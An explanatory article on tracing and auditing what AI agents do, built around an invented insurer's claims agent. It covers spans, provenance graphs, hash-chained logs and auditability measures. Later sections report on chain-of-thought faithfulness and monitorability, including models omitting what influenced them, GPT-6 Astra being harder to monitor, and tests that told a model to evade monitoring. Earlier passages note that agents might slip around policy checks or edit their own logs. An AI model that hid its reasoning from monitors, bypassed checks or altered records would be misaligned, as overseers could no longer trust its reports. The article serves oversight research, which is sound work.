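# Tracing what AI agents do as their data change, and the limits of traceability

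## What does it mean to trace what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, update records and make payments. Traceability is how well someone can follow the result of an agent's work back to the inputs, steps and parties that produced it.

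People need to trace what agents do because they use agents without checking every step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent saves its user effort only to the extent that the user stops checking each step, but the user then depends on the permissions, records and stopping points that somebody built in beforehand. A user who gets back a two-line summary of forty steps, instead of approving each one, needs some kind of record to find out what happened.

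### One run, from instruction to outcome

A chatbot takes in a message and gives back text, while an agent also acts. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of an open-source agent platform, lists the three abilities that usually distinguish agents from chatbots: planning (splitting a task into steps and revising them), memory, and the use of tools. In many agents these work together in a loop. The model produces some reasoning and a proposed action, the action returns a result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action.

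An invented insurer, for which all figures are illustrative, uses an AI agent to handle about 1,000 home-insurance claims a month. The agent can pay a claim, decline it, ask the policyholder for more information, or refer it to a person. At first, the agent receives claims as typed forms. Later the insurer also lets people send photographs of the damage, and later still it gives the agent recordings of phone calls.

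Real insurers do something close to this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that share the work on simple claims and leave the final payout decision to a person. Allianz's German pet insurance processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, though that figure doesn't separate agents from older kinds of automation. The American home insurer Hippo (2026) already uses aerial photographs for repair estimates and has announced a voice agent that takes in claims. Insurance Australia Group was still designing phone agents in July 2026, according to iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response*.

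Now suppose a policyholder types into the form that a pipe burst under the bathroom, the ceiling below is ruined, and the repair costs £2,400. The insurer's software combines the company's handling rules, the contents of the form, and a description of each tool the agent may use into one long text. This text is the instruction, and the software sends it to the model.

The model produces text in return. Some of it looks like reasoning (check first that the policy was in force), and some of it is a request in a fixed format to look up policy 4471. The model has no access to the policy database, so the software around it, called the harness, reads the request and queries the database. Each request by an agent to outside software is a tool call. The database returns a result showing that the policy was in force, that it covers escaping water, and that the policyholder pays the first £250. The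 harness usually adds this result to the long text and sends it all back to the model, which produces its next request. After another lookup or two, the model requests a payment of £2,150. The payment system returns "accepted", and the model writes a closing message to tell the policyholder that the insurer has paid.

Everything from the instruction to that last message is one run. The trace is the stored record of that run, with the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in order. The outcome is the state of the world afterwards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that announces it has booked a flight. The announcement is part of the trace, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. In the water claim, "accepted" may only mean that the payment has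 joined a queue. The bank may reject it the next morning because the policyholder has closed the account, leaving the policyholder unpaid even though the trace ends with a message reporting success.

Two features of this loop matter to anyone who later wants to know what happened. First, the agent is the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic stresses. If the harness cuts off the last page of a builder's report, the model's output will look careless even though the fault lies in ordinary software. Second, model outputs vary. An agent that gets a task right 75% of the time will get it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). If an investigator gives the agent a January claim again in March, it may take different steps and reach a different result, so most of what it did in January can't be recovered unless someone recorded it at the time.

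### Four questions about one disputed claim

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start with an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The researchers argue that three questions then matter: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Their list should also include why the agent did it, because whoever has to stop it from happening again needs to know that.

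People use "traceability" for all four, and a vendor who promises "full traceability" may mean only one of them. The example of the invented insurer shows how much the four can differ.

A policyholder claims £3,200 for a warped kitchen floor. She writes that a pipe behind the dishwasher failed and that water "had been seeping under the boards". She attaches a plumber's invoice whose only entry is "replaced corroded joint". The insurer's AI agent declines the claim because the policy excludes gradual leaks. She objects that the joint gave way while she was away for a weekend and that the water seeped for only two days. The insurer has kept the whole trace.

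Anyone who opens the trace can see that the agent retrieved the policy, read the invoice, called the "decline" tool at 14:02 with the reason "gradual damage", and sent a letter a minute later. There is little room for dispute about what happened if the trace is complete and nobody has altered it, though that is a considerable assumption.

It is harder to establish why the model made this decision. In the trace, it wrote that a corroded joint and seeping water point to a gradual leak. That may be the explanation, but the sentence is itself model output. The word "seeping", or a line in the handling rules that calls for strictness about floors, could equally have tipped the decision. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to change one element at a time and rerun the claim repeatedly, because the outputs vary, and the trace contains no such runs.

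Asking whether the agent was right to decline the claim raises two questions: whether the evidence it had justified declining, and whether the decision was correct. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a preprint about how companies release new versions of AI systems, separates provenance (where a thing came from) and traceability (how things relate to each other) from justifiability (whether the evidence available at the time supported the step). The distinction also applies to insurance claims. Given a form that mentions seeping and an invoice that mentions corrosion, declining may have been defensible, but it may also have been a mistake about the floor. That depends on how long the joint had leaked, which even a detailed record of the run won't show, so someone has to ask the plumber.

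Even with a perfect trace of an agent's run, an investigator would still have to decide which standard to use in judging whether it succeeded. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a test about booking a flight. The model failed the test as written but, in the company's view, found a better solution for the customer.

Even the narrow question of whether the agent followed a written rule can go unanswered. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every refusal above £3,000, but the software has no field for approvals. Then nobody can tell from the record whether the refusal of the floor claim broke the rule. Nian and colleagues label such cases "undecidable", as distinct from "comply" and "violate". They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the rule stays undecidable however many events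 the system logs. They admit that the result isn't deep, but it means the insurer has to think of the question before the run, when it chooses what to store.

A trace alone doesn't settle who was responsible. The trace of the floor claim lists the agent's account as the source of the refusal, but a claims manager wrote the handling rules, a software firm built the harness, another company trained the model, and executives allowed an agent to decline claims at all. Nian and colleagues point out that logs often record only the immediate executor. In their example, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data, and the log contains the second agent's request but not the first agent's part in it. Better logging would show everyone who contributed, but the insurer, a regulator or a court would still need a rule about who owed what to whom before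 any of them could be at fault.

Published definitions of traceability differ in how many of these questions they cover. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which a system acted, including the people, data, model versions and approvals involved. This mainly covers what happened, along with some of the information needed to assign responsibility. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a broader definition that covers how the system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, so that the records explain its behaviour. One engineering definition that Azarang cites is broader still, measuring whether each element of a product establishes "its reason for existing". This section's opening definition, following an outcome back to inputs, steps and parties, is closer to the narrow end. It seems better to limit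 the word to what a record can in principle provide, and to treat reasons and correctness as matters that need further work.

### Observability, auditability and accountability

Discussions of traceability often use other terms as if they were interchangeable. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, has a single principle requiring agents to be observable, accountable, explainable and auditable, all through logged execution traces. That is fine as a goal, but as a description it obscures the fact that, in ordinary cases, an agent can have one of these properties without the others.

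Observability is live insight into a running system. OpenTelemetry is a widely used set of tools for collecting data from software, and its *Observability primer* defines observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. The insurer's engineers might see on a screen that one payment in twenty is failing this morning and find the cause before lunch. But if they delete the underlying data after two weeks, nobody can trace a claim from last winter, even though their observability is excellent.

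Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict, and they propose numerical measures of how close a given record comes to this standard. If any engineer at the insurer can edit the claims log without leaving a mark, the log is not trustworthy. The trace of the floor claim may then be easy to follow but of little use to an outside auditor, especially in a dispute with the insurer, which holds the log.

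The same paper defines accountability as the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. Other work puts more weight on the people asking. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as answerability, whose elements include a forum to answer to, standards, and a process. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that a log can be evidence in such a process but can't replace it. The insurer may have logged every step of the floor claim, perhaps because the law requires it, but if the policyholder's letter gives no reference number or address for complaints, she has no way to make anyone answer for the decision.

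There is some evidence that the field has paid more attention to recording what agents do than to ways of correcting or challenging it. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation and governance texts. They found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37, a way to recover from a wrong action in 2, and a way for someone to challenge an action in 1. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a company may well have an appeals desk that its engineers never write about. The numbers are better evidence of what people who build and study agents choose to describe than of what customers encounter.

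OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, recommends that those who run AI systems ensure traceability so that others can analyse the outputs and get answers to inquiries. Nian and colleagues make the stronger claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by their own definition, since one can't determine compliance without evidence of what the system did. But it looks too strong if accountability means answerability more broadly. A regulator could make the insurer pay for every claim it wrongly declined, whatever the logs contain, and the policyholder would recognise that as a way of holding the insurer answerable. Someone would still have to establish, without the trace, that the refusal was wrong.

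### Recording the run, or checking it indirectly

There are two broad strategies for finding out what an agent did and whether it should have. One is to record the run by storing the inputs, outputs, tool calls and results as they occur, protecting them from alteration, and reading them when a question comes up. Only this strategy can reconstruct the steps behind a particular decision, such as the refusal of the floor claim. But it works only if someone chose the right things to store, and it produces more material, much of it private, than anyone will ever read in full.

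The other strategy is to check the agent without following its steps. The insurer can have experienced claims handlers decide 50 of the month's claims afresh and compare their decisions with the agent's. It can track the proportions of claims that the agent pays, declines and refers, and look for a change when photographs start to arrive. It can also search for claims that the agent should have referred to a person but didn't. These are difficult to find from traces, because an action that never took place has no entry of its own.

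Suppose the agent declined 8% of claims when they arrived as typed forms and 15% in the first month they arrived as photographs. Every run has a complete trace, and each refusal looks reasonable on its own. The change appears only when someone compares the months. The comparison can't establish whether the agent is misreading the photographs or people with doubtful claims have started sending them, and it doesn't help a policyholder who wants to know about the claim for her own floor. To answer either question, someone has to go back to individual claims and whatever the insurer stored about them.

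## How is a run recorded, and what can the record prove?

When the insurer goes back to a claim, what it finds depends partly on where the run was recorded. A payment request starts as text from the model. It then passes through the harness, often through a server that controls access to the company's tools, and through the operating systems of several machines before any money moves. Software at any of these points can keep a record, and each record has different gaps.

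### Where to put the recorder

The obvious place to record a run is inside the agent program, because every model output and tool call passes through its harness. Code there can store almost everything, including retries, failed calls and approvals. But developers have to add that code wherever something happens, and they don't do so reliably. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, observes that agent frameworks log inconsistently, and proposes a separate module that writes one entry before each action and another when the action finishes or fails. If the program crashes halfway through a payment, it can't write the second entry, but the first still shows that the payment was attempted. A recorder in the harness also shares the harness's weaknesses. For example, an agent that can write to the disk holding the log can change the log.

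A tool gateway is a server through which an agent's calls to databases, payment systems and other tools must pass. Its log doesn't depend on the agent's developers, and the gateway can block calls as well as record them. Wang (2026), writing for TrueFoundry, which sells gateways, acknowledges in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they don't record planning and tools that run inside the agent's own program, or any call that bypasses the gateway. For the burst-pipe claim, a gateway log would contain the policy lookup and the payment, but it wouldn't show that the harness had cut the last page off a builder's report before the model received it.

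The operating system can record every program that starts, every file a program opens and every network connection. These records matter most for agents that write and run their own code, because a single tool call to "run this script" can delete four hundred files. But the records are very low-level. The insurer might learn that the harness sent two kilobytes of encrypted data to the payment system at 10:00:13, but not that the data were an order to pay £2,150. The insurer gets these records only from machines it runs.

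The model provider, which runs the model, receives every text the harness sends and returns every output. The insurer doesn't control the provider's copy of these, which helps if someone suspects the insurer of editing its own log. But the provider sees only the request for a payment, and learns what happened to the payment only from what the harness includes in the next text. It may also delete its copy after a few weeks.

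Having more than one recorder is therefore useful. If the harness log contains one payment and the gateway log contains two, someone comparing them knows to investigate. Either log would have looked fine on its own.

### A run as a tree of spans

Engineers usually store a run as a set of spans. A span records one operation, with its name, start and end times, identifier, and normally the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Software can use the parent identifiers to arrange the spans into a tree.

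Different programs can only read each other's spans if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `execute_tool` for a tool call and `chat` for an exchange with a model. Under these conventions, the trace of the burst-pipe claim might look like this:

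| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | Content, if the insurer chooses to store it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `invoke_agent` claims | 10:00:00 | Handling rules; claim form for £2,400 |
| B | A | `chat` | 10:00:01 | Model requests the policy |
| C | A | `execute_tool` policy_lookup | 10:00:04 | Policy 4471 in force; covers escaping water; policyholder pays first £250 |
| D | A | `chat` | 10:00:05 | Model requests earlier claims |
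| E | A | `execute_tool` claims_history | 10:00:08 | One storm claim in 2021 |
| F | A | `chat` | 10:00:09 | Model requests a payment |
| G | A | `execute_tool` make_payment | 10:00:13 | £2,150 to policyholder; "accepted" |
| H | A | `chat` | 10:00:14 | Closing message |

The last column is optional. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. It also makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. An insurer that keeps the defaults will know that its agent looked up a policy and made a payment, but not whose policy it was or how much the agent paid. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. Photographs and phone recordings increase the need for this because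 they are larger still. The spring 2026 edition does not yet define a common format for these references and marks it as a "TODO".

The names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the field for the company behind the model from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old version unless users ask for the new one, so both are in use. An insurer that searches a year of traces for the new name may miss those that use the old name, without getting any error. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. According to Wang, the repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August.

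TinyFish's newsletter article *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* makes the more basic criticism that the fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show a developer which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits, which an auditor would want to know. An insurer can add its own fields for this.

### Which step relied on which?

In the table, every span after A has A as its parent, so the tree shows that the agent started the payment, but not whether the payment relied on the policy lookup or on the earlier storm claim. The order of the steps doesn't show this either. The agent retrieved the claims history after the policy and just before the payment, but the amount it paid didn't depend on the claims history.

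A provenance graph records these dependencies. The usual vocabulary for one is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web, published in 2013. PROV distinguishes entities, such as documents and data, from activities, which use entities and generate new ones. It also has "agents", by which it means any person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. In PROV, the main part of the burst-pipe claim comes out as follows:

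| PROV relation | In the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|
| used | The policy lookup used the policy number on the claim form |
| wasGeneratedBy | The policy lookup generated the policy record |
| wasGeneratedBy | The history lookup generated the claims history |
| used | The payment used the £2,400 on the claim form |
| used | The payment used the £250 in the policy record |
| wasGeneratedBy | The payment generated the confirmation "accepted" |
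| wasAssociatedWith | The claims agent carried out the payment |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The claims agent acted for the insurer |

If the insurer discovers that its database listed the wrong figure instead of £250 for three hundred policies, it can follow the links forward from those records to every payment that used them. With only the span tree, it would have to open each claim and work out the connection by hand.

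The "used" links are hard to get because ordinary traces rarely contain them. The insurer could change the harness to record them during the run. Otherwise someone has to infer them afterwards. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. The software first collects identifying strings from each tool result, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers. If one of them appears in the arguments of a later call, it adds a link from the earlier result to that call. It then looks for weaker evidence, such as values, search terms or column names that two steps share, and keeps these matches as candidate links. Finally, a language model receives the draft graph with the candidates and proposes changes. The software accepts only changes that refer to existing steps, respect chronological order and fit the graph's format. The three kinds of link stay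 distinguishable, so a reader can tell an exact match from a model's suggestion.

The burst-pipe claim shows how matching can go wrong. If the payment call includes the policy number, 4471, the software will link the call to the policy record. That link happens to be right, but the evidence for it is poor, because the harness could have copied the number from the claim form. The payment's more important dependency is on the £250, but the model subtracted that from £2,400, so neither figure appears in the £2,150 payment. Matching therefore can't find this link, and it will be missing unless the model proposes it at the end.

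How often such errors occur is unknown. Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten traces as a standard for comparison. They call the preliminary results promising but give no accuracy figure, and they say a full evaluation is still in progress. Their demonstrations make a good case for using the graph to read long runs. In one physics task, an agent computed a constant from several independent quantities and reused it in two later calculations. These links are easy to see in the graph, but related calls can be far apart in the chronological log.

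What a link means also depends on what the recorder counts as "used". When the model requested the payment, its input included the claims history, and a clean history might have made it more likely to request the payment. A recorder could accurately list everything in the model's input as "used", but then each step would be linked to nearly everything before it. The simpler graph above shows where the amount came from, but not what influenced the decision to pay.

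### What an auditor needs from the record

An auditor needs more than better links. Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions from the verdict an auditor should be able to give: what the action was (action recoverability), its context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with a rule (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution) and how well protected the evidence is (evidence integrity). They argue that each can fail while the other four look fine.

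They split action recoverability into two measures. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary details that the record contains for those actions. The burst-pipe trace with default settings includes all three tool calls, so its action coverage is 100%. If an auditor needs the tool, time, arguments and result to reconstruct a call, the trace's record fidelity is 50%, because it contains only two of the four. The average counts every detail equally, so omitting the amount of each payment lowers the score no more than omitting the time, and a log with a high score can still lack important details.

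Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases that the record shows, where phases include retries, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email, and gets a person's approval for the new version. Someone who sees only the final email in the log can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check. 90% coverage could mean one missing step or a thousand, so they also measure how much of the run is missing.

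They measure responsibility attribution as the share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever initiated them. They measure policy checkability as the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. Their proposition about missing fields applies to this second measure, and two imagined versions of the same claim show why it holds.

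Suppose the insurer forbids the agent to decline a claim until 14 days after the last document arrives, but the software stores every document without its date of arrival. The agent declines a claim on 20 March. If the last document, a plumber's invoice, arrived on 3 March, the agent waited 17 days and complied. If it arrived on 12 March, the agent waited 8 days and broke the rule. The record is the same in both cases, so anyone who judges from it alone has to give the same verdict in both, and would be wrong in one of them. They can only conclude that the record doesn't show whether the agent complied.

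The same gap affects every other rule that depends on when a document arrived, such as a duty to answer within 30 days of the last document or a ban on using documents that arrive after the decision. If three of the insurer's ten rules depend on the arrival date, its policy decidability is at most 70%, however much it stores.

The proof in the paper is shorter because it relies mostly on the definitions, which count a rule as decidable only if the record contains every field the rule requires. This condition is slightly too strict. For example, if the policyholder opened the claim on 10 March and the agent declined it on 15 March, the agent broke the 14-day rule no matter when the invoice arrived. A missing field prevents a verdict only in cases where the verdict depends on it, though those are likely to be the disputed cases.

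Nian and colleagues limit this to rules that a machine can check. A rule such as "don't disclose information that could identify the customer" is excluded because someone has to judge what identifies a customer. They call a run auditable if its record reaches a chosen threshold on each dimension, but they don't say where to set the thresholds, so an insurer that sets its own could pass easily.

### Can anyone trust the record?

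The fifth dimension, evidence integrity, affects all the others. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels: none; append-only, where nobody can delete or reorder entries; hash-chained; and signed. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed protected logs in a way that would expose tampering.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another text to match a given fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the text of the entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain for the warped kitchen floor, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones typically have 64 characters):

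| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58, looked up policy | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:01, read invoice: "replaced corroded joint" | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 14:02, declined claim: gradual damage | b204 | e93a |

Suppose an employee later tries to make the refusal look stronger by changing entry 2 to "replaced badly corroded joint". The altered entry's fingerprint might now be 51fd, but entry 3 still contains b204, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

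The employee could also recompute the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3. The chain would then be consistent and end in, say, 0a6b instead of e93a, and nothing within it would reveal the change. Digital signatures make this harder. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries, but the insurer has the key and could rewrite the log and sign it again.

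An outside witness closes this gap. At 14:05 the insurer sends the latest fingerprint, e93a, to an auditor or a timestamping service, which stores it with the date. The witness learns nothing about the claim from the fingerprint, but if the insurer later produces a chain that ends in 0a6b, the witness's copy won't match. The copy also exposes an insurer that drops the last entries, which the chain alone would not, because a chain cut off after entry 2 is still valid. The paper's scale stops at signatures, and leaving out witnesses seems a real omission when the agent's operator is a party to the dispute.

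Nian and colleagues point out that if a company signs an old log today, the signature protects the log only against later changes and cannot show whether anyone changed it earlier.

None of this reveals a step that was never logged. Suppose that at 14:00 the agent also opened the note of a phone call in which the policyholder said she had been away for the weekend, but a fault in the harness kept this step out of the log. The chain still runs from 1 to 3, every fingerprint matches, the signatures are valid and the witness has e93a on file. A hash chain proves that the written entries haven't changed, but it can't reveal the missing one because there is no fingerprint for it to check.

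To catch the omission, the insurer needs a second, independent record of the event. If the phone system keeps its own log of who opens which note, that log will have an entry at 14:00 with no counterpart in the chain. This only works if the second recorder is placed where it can detect the event and isn't affected by the fault that stopped the first from recording it. Without such a recorder, a step that the software failed to record looks the same as a step that never happened. Nian and colleagues leave this ambiguity as an open problem for their measure of lifecycle coverage.

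### How practical is this?

Nian and colleagues' three pieces of evidence all come from tools that they or their co-workers built. They acknowledge this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They also haven't carried out a complete audit of any single system.

The paper's evidence of a problem comes from running a program called Agent Audit on the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. These are security weaknesses, which bear on auditability only indirectly. A system that doesn't check its inputs or protect its passwords probably doesn't keep trustworthy records either, but nobody examined the projects' logs to confirm this.

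The raw count of 617 findings is also a weak guide to how serious the problems are. Only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, the open-source agent platform, it produced 680 findings and automatically set aside 615 as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its add-ons wide permissions. The six projects may not resemble OpenClaw in this respect. Several of the six are also research projects, so the scan provides little evidence about the systems that a bank or insurer would run.

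The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis, a gateway that checks and records each tool call before it runs, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% of the delays were at most about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice. Speed is therefore a poor reason not to keep good records, at least for a system like this one. The test doesn't cover the cost of storing the data or of keeping them private. Aegis writes signed, hash-chained records, which puts it at the top of the paper's scale for integrity, but it records only who or what directly carried out an action, not the full chain of delegation. It also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At three tool calls per claim, that rate would flag about 36 legitimate calls a month at the invented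 insurer.

For cases where the logs are gone, the researchers propose identifying the agent that wrote a text from the text itself. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with access to the keys can later test which agent's pattern a passage fits. In experiments with four to six agents working together, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 21 to 24%, compared with 0 to 4% for rival methods.

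These two results use different measures, so the gap between them isn't simply a fall in accuracy. The lower result, 21 to 24%, is also hard to interpret. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so the method would do little or no better than chance if its score were a plain share of correct guesses. The rival methods' much lower scores suggest a stricter measure, but the paper leaves the details to a separate publication. The method works only if someone builds in the patterns before the agents write anything. It can then help establish which agent wrote a passage, but not whether an agent followed a rule, and it can't repair an altered log.

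### When a run crosses into another organisation

Many runs involve more than one company. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a repair company's agent to price the damaged ceiling, and gets back "£2,400". The insurer's trace contains the request and the reply. Only the repair company's log, if it kept one, shows whether its agent examined the photographs, took the figure from a standard price list or passed the job to a subcontractor.

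A shared identifier can at least link the two logs. Wang notes that conventions now exist for passing a trace identifier along with calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. If both companies support this, their spans share an identifier, and an investigator knows where to look next. But the identifier doesn't give the insurer the right to read the repair company's log. The repair company may also have deleted its spans after a month or left content recording switched off.

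Even the model's identity can be uncertain. The recording software fills in the field for the model's provider using the information available to it, and OpenTelemetry warns that this entry may be wrong because some services pass requests on to other companies' models.

Often the connection breaks simply because an output is copied. Nian and colleagues point out that people and programs routinely copy agents' outputs into emails, reports and ticketing systems, which strip away the execution data. If an employee pastes the quote for the ceiling into an email, for example, the email contains the number but not the data linking it to the agent's run.

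Signatures help with part of this. If the repair company signs its quote, the insurer can prove what the company sent, even if the company later denies it. Nian and colleagues also discuss a 2025 proposal for signed tokens that state what an agent may do and on whose behalf. These would show that the insurer authorised its agent to request a quote, but not what the agents did next.

The paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to reach a joint verdict from partial records without any one party holding all of them. Until someone solves this problem, the insurer's access to the rest of the run depends mostly on its contract with the repair company. Before the first claim, the two parties have to agree what the repair company will record, how long it will keep the records and when it will hand them over.

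## Can a trace show why an agent acted or failed?

Even if every company involved in a run kept good logs and handed them over, the trace of the warped kitchen floor claim would contain only one explanation of why the agent declined it, and the model wrote that explanation. An investigator who doubts it can ask how reliable such explanations are in general, rerun the claim with something changed, or search the trace for the step where the run went wrong.

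### Does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many models write a chain of thought, text that works through the problem, before they answer or call a tool. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reading the text is not enough to tell whether it is faithful, because an invented justification can look as sensible as a true one. Experimenters therefore introduce an influence they control and check whether the text mentions it.

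*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual experiment for testing whether a chain of thought is faithful. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a hint that favours another answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks it is D. They ignore cases where the model sticks with B. If it switches to D, they count the chain of thought as unfaithful unless it mentions the professor.

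Up to 2025, this test gave discouraging results. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated it on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint that had changed the answer, in line with earlier studies. When the hint was in the formatting, such as black squares next to the suggested answer, nearly all of them left it out.

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual reading of these numbers. They argue that a written explanation can't list everything that affected an answer, so one that leaves out the hint may be incomplete rather than false. To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the text had mattered even though it never mentioned the hint. They also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at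 least one of sixteen attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two, it stayed below half. When the hint was in the formatting, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention.

This is good evidence that chains of thought are not mere decoration, but it is less useful to an investigator. If all the questions were alike, a 90% chance over sixteen attempts would require only a 13% chance on each, and the insurer's trace contains one attempt. If the line in the handling rules about strictness on floors changed the decision but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the investigator will miss it whether the reasoning was unfaithful or just incomplete.

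*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other problems that the hint test can miss. First, a model may need to write at length to reach the right answer even though the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether the answers get worse. Second, the exact choice of words may carry hidden information. To test for that, researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and again check whether the answers get worse. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of such tests.

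### What changes when the influence comes through a tool?

In the hint test, the influence is part of the question. Agents get much of their information from tools instead, and the chain of thought seems to be a worse guide to how that information influences them.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models. They asked for views on disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included signs of the user's leanings. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, they counted how many chains of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

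All 15 models recorded this less often when the preference arrived through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it outright.

Part of the gap between messages and tools may be an artefact, because each question has two sides and an answer can match the user's preference by coincidence. If tool results influence a model less than messages do, a larger share of the matches with tool results will be coincidences, in which the model made no decision to follow the preference and so has none to record. The researchers left out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduced this problem but probably didn't remove it. They also relied on another model to judge the chains of thought. A second judge gave higher scores overall,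 but the main findings held.

The insurer can't rely on an instruction to fix this. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because the models more often followed a preference in the user's message without recording it. If the claims agent retrieves an email in which a manager complains about floor claims, its chain of thought may well leave out the email's influence.

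### GPT-6 Astra and the trend

Better models still have this problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did and what influenced it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the monitor was asked questions about tasks Astra had performed, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the older model at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and more of Astra's were empty or nearly empty than the older model's. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote longer chains of thought.

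The gap didn't close everywhere. On a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Similarly, the reasoning in the floor claim may present the refusal as following from the invoice alone. Oddly, Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the influence more often than the older model's did, so an investigator should read the final answers as well as the reasoning.

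OpenAI ran these tests itself. It also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that the most worrying results came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. For claims handling, the relevant decline is the one in ordinary tests, because nobody has told the insurer's agent to hide anything. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible.

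### When the provider shows only a summary

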